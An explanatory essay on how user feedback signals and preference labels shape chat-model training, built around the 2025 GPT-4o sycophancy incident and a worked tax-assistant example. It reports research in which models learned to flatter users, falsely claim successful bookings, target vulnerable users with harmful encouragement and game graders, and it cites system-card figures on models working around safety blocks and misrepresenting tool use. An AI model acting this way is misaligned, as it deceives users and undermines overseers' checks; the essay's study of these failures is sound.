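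One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers these clicks generally useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a model trained on several rewards responds to their combined total, so adding one reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

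A modest change in how rewards are weighted can change which answer scores higher. In an invented example, an honest answer about a business idea scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings make up 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer does, by 0.72 to 0.64.

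OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model without live users, generally looked good, and so did its A/B test. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the model despite their impressions because the test results were positive and the users who had tried it seemed to like it, a decision it later described as the wrong call.

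Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four of them said that users in an A/B test preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations too readily and praised users extravagantly.

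The A/B test gave OpenAI less assurance than it seemed to. The company had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a good thumbs rate in the test could mean only that the training had worked. Return visits were a separate measure, but people may come back for flattery as well as for help. The testers, by contrast, knew the Model Spec well and judged the model against it.

The update reached all users by Friday, April 25, and complaints began immediately. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI also found that the model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

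It is unclear how much of this the thumbs reward caused. OpenAI says only that each of the combined changes may have contributed, and that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases. Later research makes the suspicion that memory contributed more plausible. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, tested 14 models and found that placing a user profile just before a question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, without further training.

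Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI employees on other causes. One said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, and another said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that OpenAI had given too much weight to conversations that users liked. But the restored version, from late March, was also too sycophantic, as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said of "the last couple of" updates. The reward added in April can't explain the behaviour of a March model, so it probably strengthened an existing tendency. The March version may still have learned from clicks in some other way, because OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company uses thumbs data to shape its models but doesn't say when it started.

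### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Researchers had already tested how far a model might go to win approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had a Llama model with 8 billion parameters talk to simulated users, played by other language models. The simulated users rated its answers. The researchers used KTO to train the model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the updated model. They created four situations in which a bad answer could earn a good rating:

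| Situation | Why a bad answer earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | The user wanted support for a harmful plan, such as taking drugs | To encourage the plan |
| Booking a trip | The booking failed, but the user couldn't see the error | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user enjoyed the harmful option if they took it | To leave out the drawbacks |
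| Political questions | The user's question revealed their opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The Llama model had been through safety training and almost always behaved well at the start, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters showed the same pattern.

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers also tested the model with few such users. In the therapy setting, they gave each simulated user a short background that hinted at their character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to identify and encourage those users while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

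A calculation with made-up numbers shows why a tiny group can have this effect. Suppose 60% of ordinary users but only 10% of vulnerable users give sensible advice a thumbs-up, while 20% of ordinary users and 90% of vulnerable users give one to harmful encouragement.

| What the model does | Ordinary users (98%) | Vulnerable users (2%) | Overall thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sensible advice | 60% | 10% | 59.0% |
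| Encourages everyone | 20% | 90% | 21.4% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 60% | 90% | 60.6% |

The model gets the most approval by treating the two groups differently. Its overall approval rate rises by only 1.6 percentage points, which a product team would see as a small improvement.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety data into each round of training. Even when this made up three-quarters of the data, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the problem was shrinking. The second was to have GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped lying about successful bookings and instead discouraged people from travelling, for example by bringing up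 the weather in New York. The filter was less likely to flag this as harmful.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. These tests rarely contain the cues that trigger the targeted behaviour, so the researchers recommend inspecting the model's answers to the kinds of prompts used in training.

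The users in the experiment were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made them reward harm. They describe the setup for advice on risky choices as unrealistic. The results therefore show what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often people give it. The models were also small by current standards. A more capable model might follow its principles better, but it might also be better at working out who is vulnerable.

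Figures from OpenAI suggest that developers can't dismiss very small groups of users. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, the company analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put that at about 560,000 people. These people wouldn't necessarily reward harmful answers, but an A/B test with 100,000 users would include only about 70 of them, too few to affect an average.

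### What sycophantic answers do to real people

Several experiments have since measured how people rate sycophantic answers and how those answers affect them afterwards. The largest effects come from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. The researchers first compared 11 models with people who had answered similar requests for advice, and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the writers of these posts were in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time.

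The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones:

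| | Imagined conflict, first experiment | Imagined conflict, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had read sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair". If these users had clicked to approve an answer, they would have been sincere, but their clicks would have rewarded an answer that made them less likely to apologise.

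The study measured intentions right after one exchange and did not check whether participants later made up with the other person. It also compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones, because the researchers found that people often took neutral replies as support. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so.

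In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one and found weaker effects. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict. The sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's point of view less, than the neutral one did.

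In their three-week study, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed a personal matter with it every other day. People with the sycophantic chatbot found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to follow its advice. Over the same period, they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The difference is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. But the sycophantic version would have scored higher on any rating of the chatbot itself that a company might collect.

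Asking users later how satisfied they are with a chatbot may only confirm their first impression. In the three-week study, the sycophantic chatbot kept its lead on helpfulness, and people felt more understood by it as the weeks went on. This weakens the case for OpenAI's response to the GPT-4o incident, when it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Asking users how the decision turned out, or how things are with their partner, would be more informative.

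People don't always choose flattery by mistake. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, then chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them best. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Participants therefore wanted different things from a chatbot, which a count of their choices wouldn't show.

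Whether people notice sycophancy seems to depend on the task and the question they are asked. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied novices who used chatbots to solve technical problems. The vast majority couldn't tell a sycophantic chatbot from an ordinary one, and rated both as highly helpful and reliable. One participant rated a chatbot as unreliable because it had diagnosed a problem that the participant didn't believe existed. But in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people who answered direct questions about uncritical agreement and excessive flattery easily separated highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, with average ratings 2.3 standard deviations apart. Those conversations were about personal and moral matters, where flattery may be easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis. Even so, a product team trying to detect sycophancy will learn more from asking users about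 it directly than from counting thumbs-ups.

### Paid raters also reward agreement

Researchers knew about this problem in preference labels before anyone blamed thumbs data for it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one, and training a model to score higher with the reward model sometimes made it less truthful.

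Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta have since measured how strong this preference is. They used a language model to grade how far each answer validated the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. The model's grades matched human labels about 92% of the time on a set of examples. The researchers then examined three public datasets: Anthropic's HH-RLHF, in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer; visitors' votes from Chatbot Arena; and the five-country Community Alignment data.

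| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both answers were equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference in favour of agreement | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| The same, when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

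Part of the overall difference comes from cases where the user was right and the answer that agreed deserved to win. The last row is a better test because the user's claim there was wrong. Arena's voters still strongly favoured agreement, crowdworkers favoured it only slightly, and Community Alignment's participants tended to prefer answers that didn't agree. When the stakes were high, the preference for agreement roughly doubled among Arena's voters and almost disappeared among the crowdworkers.

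This suggests that people choosing for themselves may reward unjustified agreement more than people following instructions. But the comparison is imperfect because the three groups saw different prompts and answers. Community Alignment's answers were also so often equally agreeable that its participants had fewer chances to show a preference.

Training can amplify even a weak preference, as in the savings example. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Arena. Suppose a policy starts by giving an agreeable and a critical answer equally often, and the two are otherwise equally good. With a KL penalty weight of 0.1, the exact solution to the RLHF objective would raise the agreeable answer's share to 97%. Real training stops short of this solution and uses many other signals, so the effect would usually be smaller.

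Replacing people with AI judges doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with rubrics that emphasised values such as empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. They deliberately chose values that seemed likely to cause problems, and randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer who writes "be supportive" in a rubric should also specify when the model should disagree.

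One advantage of raters over users is that a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer. As Williams and colleagues point out, it can therefore only learn tricks that work on raters in general. Users reveal their opinions, mood and history as they chat, and the model can learn to adapt to each of them. Raters lose this advantage when they judge their own conversations, because they reveal themselves in the same way. But they can still follow an instruction to mark down empty praise, and a developer can check whether they did.

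### Can the user check the answer?

People who defend training on users' reactions have a reasonable case. Han and colleagues at Meta argue that expert annotators follow a company's guidelines and may not share the priorities of everyday users, the people the product is for. Cursor's developers add that someone trying to get work done is harder to fool than a simulation. Critics reply that a model can win a person's approval while acting against that person's interests. Cheng and colleagues argue that training for immediate satisfaction has probably already pushed models towards appeasing people.

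These claims conflict less once it is clear what the user can check, and how soon.

| Request | Can the user check the result? | What happened in practice | Value of approval as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and length | Yes, the user decides what suits them | People rephrase requests to get the style they want | High for that user, less for others |
| Code to run now | Mostly, within minutes | Cursor's users kept or removed the model's edits | High for visible faults, low for hidden ones |
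| A booking | Only later | Simulated users rewarded false confirmations, as Williams and colleagues found | Low until the outcome is known |
| An unfamiliar technical problem | Often not | Novices liked a sycophantic chatbot as much as an ordinary one in *Invisible Saboteurs* | Low without a test or an expert |
| Advice about a conflict | Rarely, and perhaps months later | People preferred endorsement and became less willing to make amends, according to Cheng and colleagues | Low, since it mainly shows how the user felt |

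Cursor's claim is most convincing for code, because users can easily tell when a program crashes. But a program can run without errors and still contain a security hole that its user never notices. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on both coding and factual questions. Cursor can partly address this by measuring whether edits stay in the code, but edits with undetected security holes stay as well.

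Meta's claim is strongest on matters of taste. If a user prefers short answers, no annotator has grounds to overrule them. The claim is much weaker for personal advice, where the user knows their situation better than any rater but is also the most likely to want a particular answer. In the savings example, the user knows how much money is at stake, but that doesn't help them predict the share price.

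Being able to check an answer doesn't help users who don't want to. Anyone who asks a political question can look up the other side's arguments, but the simulated users in the 2024 experiment still rewarded agreement. So a developer also needs to ask whether users have a reason to prefer a particular answer regardless of the facts.

### When the business depends on people coming back

Companies also have commercial reasons to give weight to approval. By April 2025, the share of people who returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson, defended the measure by saying that a return visit "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is often true, since people abandon tools that don't work, but they may also return to a chatbot that is bad for them. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review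 of delusions associated with AI, cites research in which conversations tended to continue when a chatbot endorsed a user's delusions or told them they were part of something grand. This is only a correlation, and people with strong delusions might talk for longer anyway, but a long conversation can still be a warning sign.

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and independent testers found it better at recognising mental health problems, but some users complained that it was cold. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) report in *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that in December Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They say these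 signals include one-click feedback, and that Altman thinks OpenAI has dealt with the worst effects of training on it. They also quote someone who worked on GPT-4o and remembered a "'wow' bump" in daily users. The company therefore had evidence that this kind of training can go wrong, but also that it works commercially.

Some GPT-4o users would say that nothing went wrong for them. Fortune (2026) reports that people protested when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. OpenAI said that 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which Fortune estimated at about 100,000 people. These people had used the model for a long time and could compare it with newer ones, so it would be condescending to assume that they had all been fooled. But they were also the users most attached to it, just as those who complained loudest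 in April 2025 were the most annoyed, so neither group's reaction can show how the model affected everyone else.

A developer may be able to give such users the warmth they miss without the unearned agreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied both the tone and the content of replies. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends, while endorsement had a large effect in either style. This supports using clicks to learn how friendly an answer should be, and a written standard to decide whether it should agree. Separating tone from agreement in training is harder. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite evidence that models trained to be warm can become less accurate and more sycophantic. A developer who trains on clicks to improve tone should therefore test after every update whether the model still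 tells users when they are wrong.

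## Using both kinds of feedback after release

Production data can show where a released model is failing, and developers can use preference labels to train the next version to do better. They can combine the two in a loop. When they notice a change in the production signals, they read conversations to find the fault behind it, write a test for that fault and collect labels aimed at it. They then retrain the model, test it offline, run an A/B test, release the new version in stages and keep watching the signals. The following example uses an invented chat assistant that gives 10 million answers a week, 200,000 of them about tax.

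### From a rise in thumbs-downs to a named fault

Users normally click thumbs-down on 0.30% of the tax answers, or 600 a week. After an update that changed both the model and the page layout, the rate rises to 0.42%, or 840 a week. The extra 240 clicks are far more than chance would produce on this topic. But the total for all topics rises only from 30,000 to 30,240, which is within its normal range, so the team would miss the problem if it didn't count each topic separately. New and long-standing users both click more, so an influx of new users doesn't explain the rise.

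The team reads 200 randomly chosen thumbs-down conversations to find out what went wrong. It also reads 200 from before the update, because users would have made some of the complaints without the update. It then scales both samples up to weekly totals.

| Cause of the thumbs-down | Before: sample | Before: per week | After: sample | After: per week | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model assumed a country or tax year | 20 | 60 | 50 | 210 | +150 |
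| The model made another mistake | 40 | 120 | 30 | 126 | +6 |
| The interface failed | 50 | 150 | 60 | 252 | +102 |
| The answer was right, but the user disliked the tax rule | 50 | 150 | 35 | 147 | −3 |
| Unclear | 40 | 120 | 25 | 105 | −15 |

The model was at fault in 40% of the later complaints, but it accounts for 65% of the increase (156 of 240). These estimates are rough because they come from samples of 200, so the increase of 150 in the first row could be anything from about 95 to 205. The interface problem is that tables don't fit on phone screens, which engineers can fix without changing the model. If the team had trained on all 840 thumbs-downs, it would have penalised the model for hundreds of answers that were fine.

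In practice, the cause of complaints can be harder to identify. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about the company's coding assistant in spring 2026 to three product changes, none of which altered the model's weights. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and told the model to keep its text short. Each change affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a general decline, and at first the company struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

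The tax team also reads 300 tax conversations chosen without regard to ratings. In 24 of them (8%), the model assumed a country or year. That implies about 16,000 faulty answers a week, but only 210 of them, about one in 76, received a thumbs-down. Most users evidently don't notice the fault, so a fall in thumbs-downs would be weak evidence that the team had fixed it.

Next, the team defines the fault precisely enough for two readers to agree on whether an answer has it. The fault occurs when the right answer depends on the user's country or tax year, the conversation doesn't give it, and the model assumes a country or year without saying so. In a good answer, the model states its assumption. It asks the user first only if the possible answers differ so much that none would be useful.

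### Writing the test and collecting the labels

The team writes the test before it trains anything. The test has 500 prompts, of which 300 leave out the country or year and 200 include everything the model needs. A language model grades the answers, and tax specialists check a sample of its grades. The current model silently assumes the missing detail on 96 of the 300 incomplete prompts (32%) and asks an unnecessary question on 8 of the 200 complete ones (4%). A new version can go forward only if it makes silent assumptions on at most 10% of the incomplete prompts and asks unnecessary questions on at most 6% of the complete ones.

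The second limit guards against over-correction, which happens in practice. In Anthropic's 2026 tests, Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

To teach the model the difference, raters need pairs in which only one answer has the fault. If the model goes wrong 32% of the time, two answers to the same prompt will differ in this way on 2 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 44% of prompts. If the model generates four answers, at least one will be good and one bad on 1 − 0.32⁴ − 0.68⁴ = 78% of prompts. The real figures would be lower, because the model will get some prompts right every time and others wrong every time. Still, generating extra answers costs much less than paying people to compare two equally good ones.

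The team therefore samples four answers per prompt, uses the grader to find promising pairs, and sends 2,000 of them to tax specialists, who don't see the grader's output. At $22.50 per rating, as in the earlier budget, this costs $45,000. Some of the prompts come from conversations that drew a thumbs-down, but the specialists' choices provide the labels, not the users' clicks. None of the prompts appear in the test. The specialists find no useful difference in 160 pairs, which leaves 1,840. The team mixes these with general preference pairs so that the model doesn't get worse at other tasks.

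### What the new version has to pass

The first retrained model makes silent assumptions on only 7% of incomplete prompts, but it asks unnecessary questions on 9% of complete ones, so it fails. The team spends $9,000 on another 400 pairs in which the preferred response answers a complete prompt directly. The second version makes silent assumptions on 8% of incomplete prompts and asks unnecessary questions on 5% of complete ones. It also does as well as the old model on broader tests of mathematics, code, safety and sycophancy, so it can go to an A/B test.

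The test lasts two weeks, with 10% of users on each version and the table problem fixed in both. The team chooses one main metric, the rate of silent assumptions, and several guardrail metrics, which must not get worse by more than a set amount however good the main result is. To allow for chance, the new version must stay within each limit even at the unfavourable end of the 95% confidence interval.

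| Measure | Old version | New version | Needed for release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent assumptions, in 1,000 graded tax answers per version | 8.0% | 2.6% | Below 4% |
| Unnecessary questions, in the same answers | 3.0% | 3.6% | Below 5% |
| Thumbs-downs, on 40,000 tax answers per version | 148 | 118 | No more than 10% higher |
| Sycophantic answers, in 5,000 graded answers per version on all topics | 3.0% | 3.1% | No more than 1 point higher |
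| Typical response time | 4.0 seconds | 4.1 seconds | Below 4.4 seconds |

The new version passes. Thumbs-downs alone wouldn't have shown that the fix worked, because their true rate could be anything from 37% lower to 2% higher. Grading 1,000 random answers from each version gives a clear result because the graders notice a fault that most users overlook.

The team then raises the new version's share of users to 25%, 50% and 100%, pausing for several days at each stage. The new version gave about 2 million answers during the A/B test, so a fault affecting one answer in a million would have appeared about twice, too few times for anyone to see a pattern. Once everyone has the new version, the same fault appears ten times a week. Anthropic has promised similar pauses, which it calls soak periods, for changes to Claude Code that might make the model less capable. Its instruction telling the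 model to write less had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests run after the complaints showed a 3% drop in performance.

After the release, the tax team still grades 300 random tax answers a week and runs the 500-prompt test on every new version. It also has to update the test each year, because the correct figures for "this year" change.

### Why a reward can't also be the check

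The team could have saved most of the $45,000 by using its grader as the reward, but then the grader's scores would no longer have been reliable. Suppose 80 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and the grader flags 72 of them and misses 8. Training against the grader mainly removes the faults it can detect, say 68 of the 72. The grader now flags only 4 faulty answers, which looks like a 94% drop, but 12 remain, so the real drop is 85%. The share of faults it detects has fallen from nine in ten to one in three, although nobody has changed the grader. With more training, the model might learn to add a phrase like "assuming the standard rules apply", which passes the grader even though it doesn't tell the user which country's rules it means.

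If a developer rewards thumbs-ups, a higher thumbs-up rate in an A/B test mainly shows that the training worked, as with GPT-4o in April 2025. Clicks kept out of training show whether the model can win approval from new people, but not whether they approve of the right things. An independent check needs different weaknesses from the reward. Specialists could read a random sample of responses, or the developer could record what happened afterwards. A test also loses its independence if a team trains fifty versions and releases the one that scores best on it.

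One way to protect a test is to write it after training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes two such tests. In one, a second model has just blocked an action as unsafe. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI adds that never failing such a test doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

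### What each signal should be used for

| Signal | Prompt an investigation? | Block a release? | Enter training? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-down on one topic | Yes, if outside its normal range | Yes, if clearly higher than for the old version | Send the prompts to raters; don't use the click alone | It arrives quickly but mixes bad answers with bad news and layout faults |
| Thumbs-ups and hearts | Yes, including after a sudden rise | A rise should never outweigh a failed test | Only for tone, with a low weight | People also reward flattery |
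| Edits and deleted output | Yes | Yes, if users keep less of the output | Yes, without edits that add facts only the user knew | They show what the user wanted to change |
| Complaints in follow-up messages | Yes | Yes, if they increase | Yes, after separating corrections from personal wishes | They often name the fault |
| Return visits and time spent | Yes, in either direction | A large fall can; a rise isn't proof of quality | No | They depend on the whole product, and rewarding them could encourage dependence |
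| Known outcomes, such as failed code or a cancelled booking | Yes | Yes | Yes, balanced by topic | They don't depend on the user noticing the fault |
| Fault rate in randomly sampled answers | Yes | Yes | Only if something else does the checking | It covers silent users but only the faults already named |
| Concerns from expert testers | Yes | Yes, even without a number | After raters have compared suitable answers | Testers can notice faults that no metric covers |
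| Response time and crashes | Yes | Yes | No, unless the model's own actions cause them | Most are engineering problems |

Whether a signal suits training also depends on what the developer is training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 in ChatGPT has a router that sends each question to a faster or a slower model, and OpenAI continuously trains the router on signals such as when users switch models. A switch is fairly direct evidence of whether the router chose well, but much weaker evidence of the quality of a particular sentence.

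Signals that are too noisy for training can still supply test questions. OpenAI now tests new models on old conversations in which users had reported factual errors. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the new model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than its predecessor's. Its answers were only 3% less likely to contain an error, because they made more claims, so a user who needs the whole answer to be right would barely notice the improvement. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also checked whether the model repeated the exact error the user had reported, and it did this much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

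### How OpenAI changed its reviews

Before April 2025, the safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do with the model. OpenAI used tests for made-up facts and deception mainly to track progress. After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it said that hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems could block a launch, even if the A/B test looked good and the evidence against launching was an indirect measure or a tester's impression. It promised to give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision and to add sycophancy tests to the release process. For some updates, it would also let users opt in to an early "alpha" version and give feedback before launch. It said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

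The first change is the most important, because in April 2025 the company's testers warned it but no rule required it to act. Alpha testing is less certain to help with sycophancy, because volunteers may be unusually keen on the product and can enjoy flattery as much as anyone else. They are more useful if the company asks them to describe faults than if it counts their clicks.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the new default model for paying users did significantly worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm. Live experiments showed no increase in bad responses, so OpenAI released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the discrepancy. As in 2025, the live results were reassuring while other evidence was worrying. But this live test counted undesirable responses rather than approval, which is a much better reason for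 confidence. Conversations about self-harm are uncommon, however, so a small experiment might include too few of the dangerous ones to detect an increase. The simulated conversations were deliberately difficult, so their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

### Measuring behaviour in live traffic

System cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's tests, now include some measurements from real use. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored the model's answers for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real ones, and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy, the main GPT-5 model 0.052, and the reasoning version 0.040, with lower scores being better. In early A/B tests, a random sample of the main model's answers showed that sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among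 paying users.

The live figures roughly match the 64% drop in the offline score, which suggests that the offline test was realistic. But OpenAI had trained the model on a sycophancy score and doesn't say whether a different grader produced the live results. If the grader was the same, both results could overstate the improvement. The percentages also don't show how common sycophancy was to begin with. A 69% drop could mean a fall from 10% of answers to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

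Developers can also act on feedback between major releases. In October 2025, OpenAI replaced the August version of ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. It reported that the new version gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards in conversations with people in distress.

OpenAI has since developed a way to estimate live behaviour before release. Its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations, removes the old model's last answer and has the new model write a replacement. Graders count the faults in the replacements, then count faults again in real traffic after the release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports a test of the method on about 1.3 million conversations. The typical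 forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a fault that occurred 10 times in 100,000 answers might have been forecast to occur 15 times. In the 13 cases where a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 12 times, while OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, did so 7 times.

For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, partly because many rates hardly changed. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't match the live system closely enough, and engineers can improve that match. The method also can't measure faults that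 occur in fewer than about one message in 200,000, so developers still need targeted tests for rare dangers.

### Practice at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes almost the whole loop. The company sampled a million conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their own lives. A language model judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, with higher rates for spirituality (38%) and relationships (25%). Anthropic worked on relationships first because they made up 12% of the conversations and so accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others.

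The company turned these patterns of pushback into artificial conversations. Claude wrote two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. These grades took the place of the tax specialists' labels. Anthropic then tested the new model on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, which users had shared through the thumbs buttons. The new model had to continue each conversation from partway through, as if it had written the earlier answers itself. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6.

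Anthropic acknowledges that it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data, since much else changed between the models. The test also favours newer models, because Anthropic chose conversations in which older ones had failed. Anthropic would need to train the same model with and without the new data to isolate its effect.

Anthropic also monitors how its own staff use new models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

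Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports the results of automated safety and tone tests run during development as changes from Gemini 3.6 Flash. The two models performed similarly, with few unjustified refusals. These results show whether a model has got better or worse, but not how often users encounter a fault. Outside researchers can provide some of the missing information. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) scored 8,830 responses from eight Gemini models on five-point scales for qualities including sycophancy and truthfulness. Keough argues that pass-or-fail tests hide differences of degree. In the tax team's test, for example, an answer passes whether it opens with its assumption or mentions it briefly in the last line.

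### What the loop can miss

A complaint rate can fall because the people who complained have left. Suppose 8,000 satisfied users click thumbs-down on 0.1% of answers, and 2,000 dissatisfied users do so on 2%. If everyone gets the same number of answers, the overall rate is 0.48%. If half the dissatisfied users leave, it drops to 0.31%, although no answer has improved. In an A/B test, the team can avoid mistaking such a drop for an improvement by following everyone it assigned to each version, including those who stopped using the product. It can also ask a sample of former users why they left.

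Averages can hide faults that affect only some users. In August 2025, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for one Claude model to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. After an unrelated change, the error affected 16% of requests in the worst hour. A user's later requests tended to go to the same server, so some people got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. Spot checks and trial releases to small groups didn't reveal the error, and privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. In response, Anthropic planned to run quality tests continuously on its live systems.

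Random samples have the same weakness on a smaller scale. If 2% of the people who ask about tax live abroad, the team's weekly sample of 300 conversations will include about six from that group. The team would need to sample them separately to notice that the model was failing them. Some conversations may also be unavailable. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues exclude business accounts, temporary chats, users who don't allow their data to improve models, and any conversation with an attached file from their simulations. With a similar filter, the team would lose every conversation in which someone uploaded a tax form.

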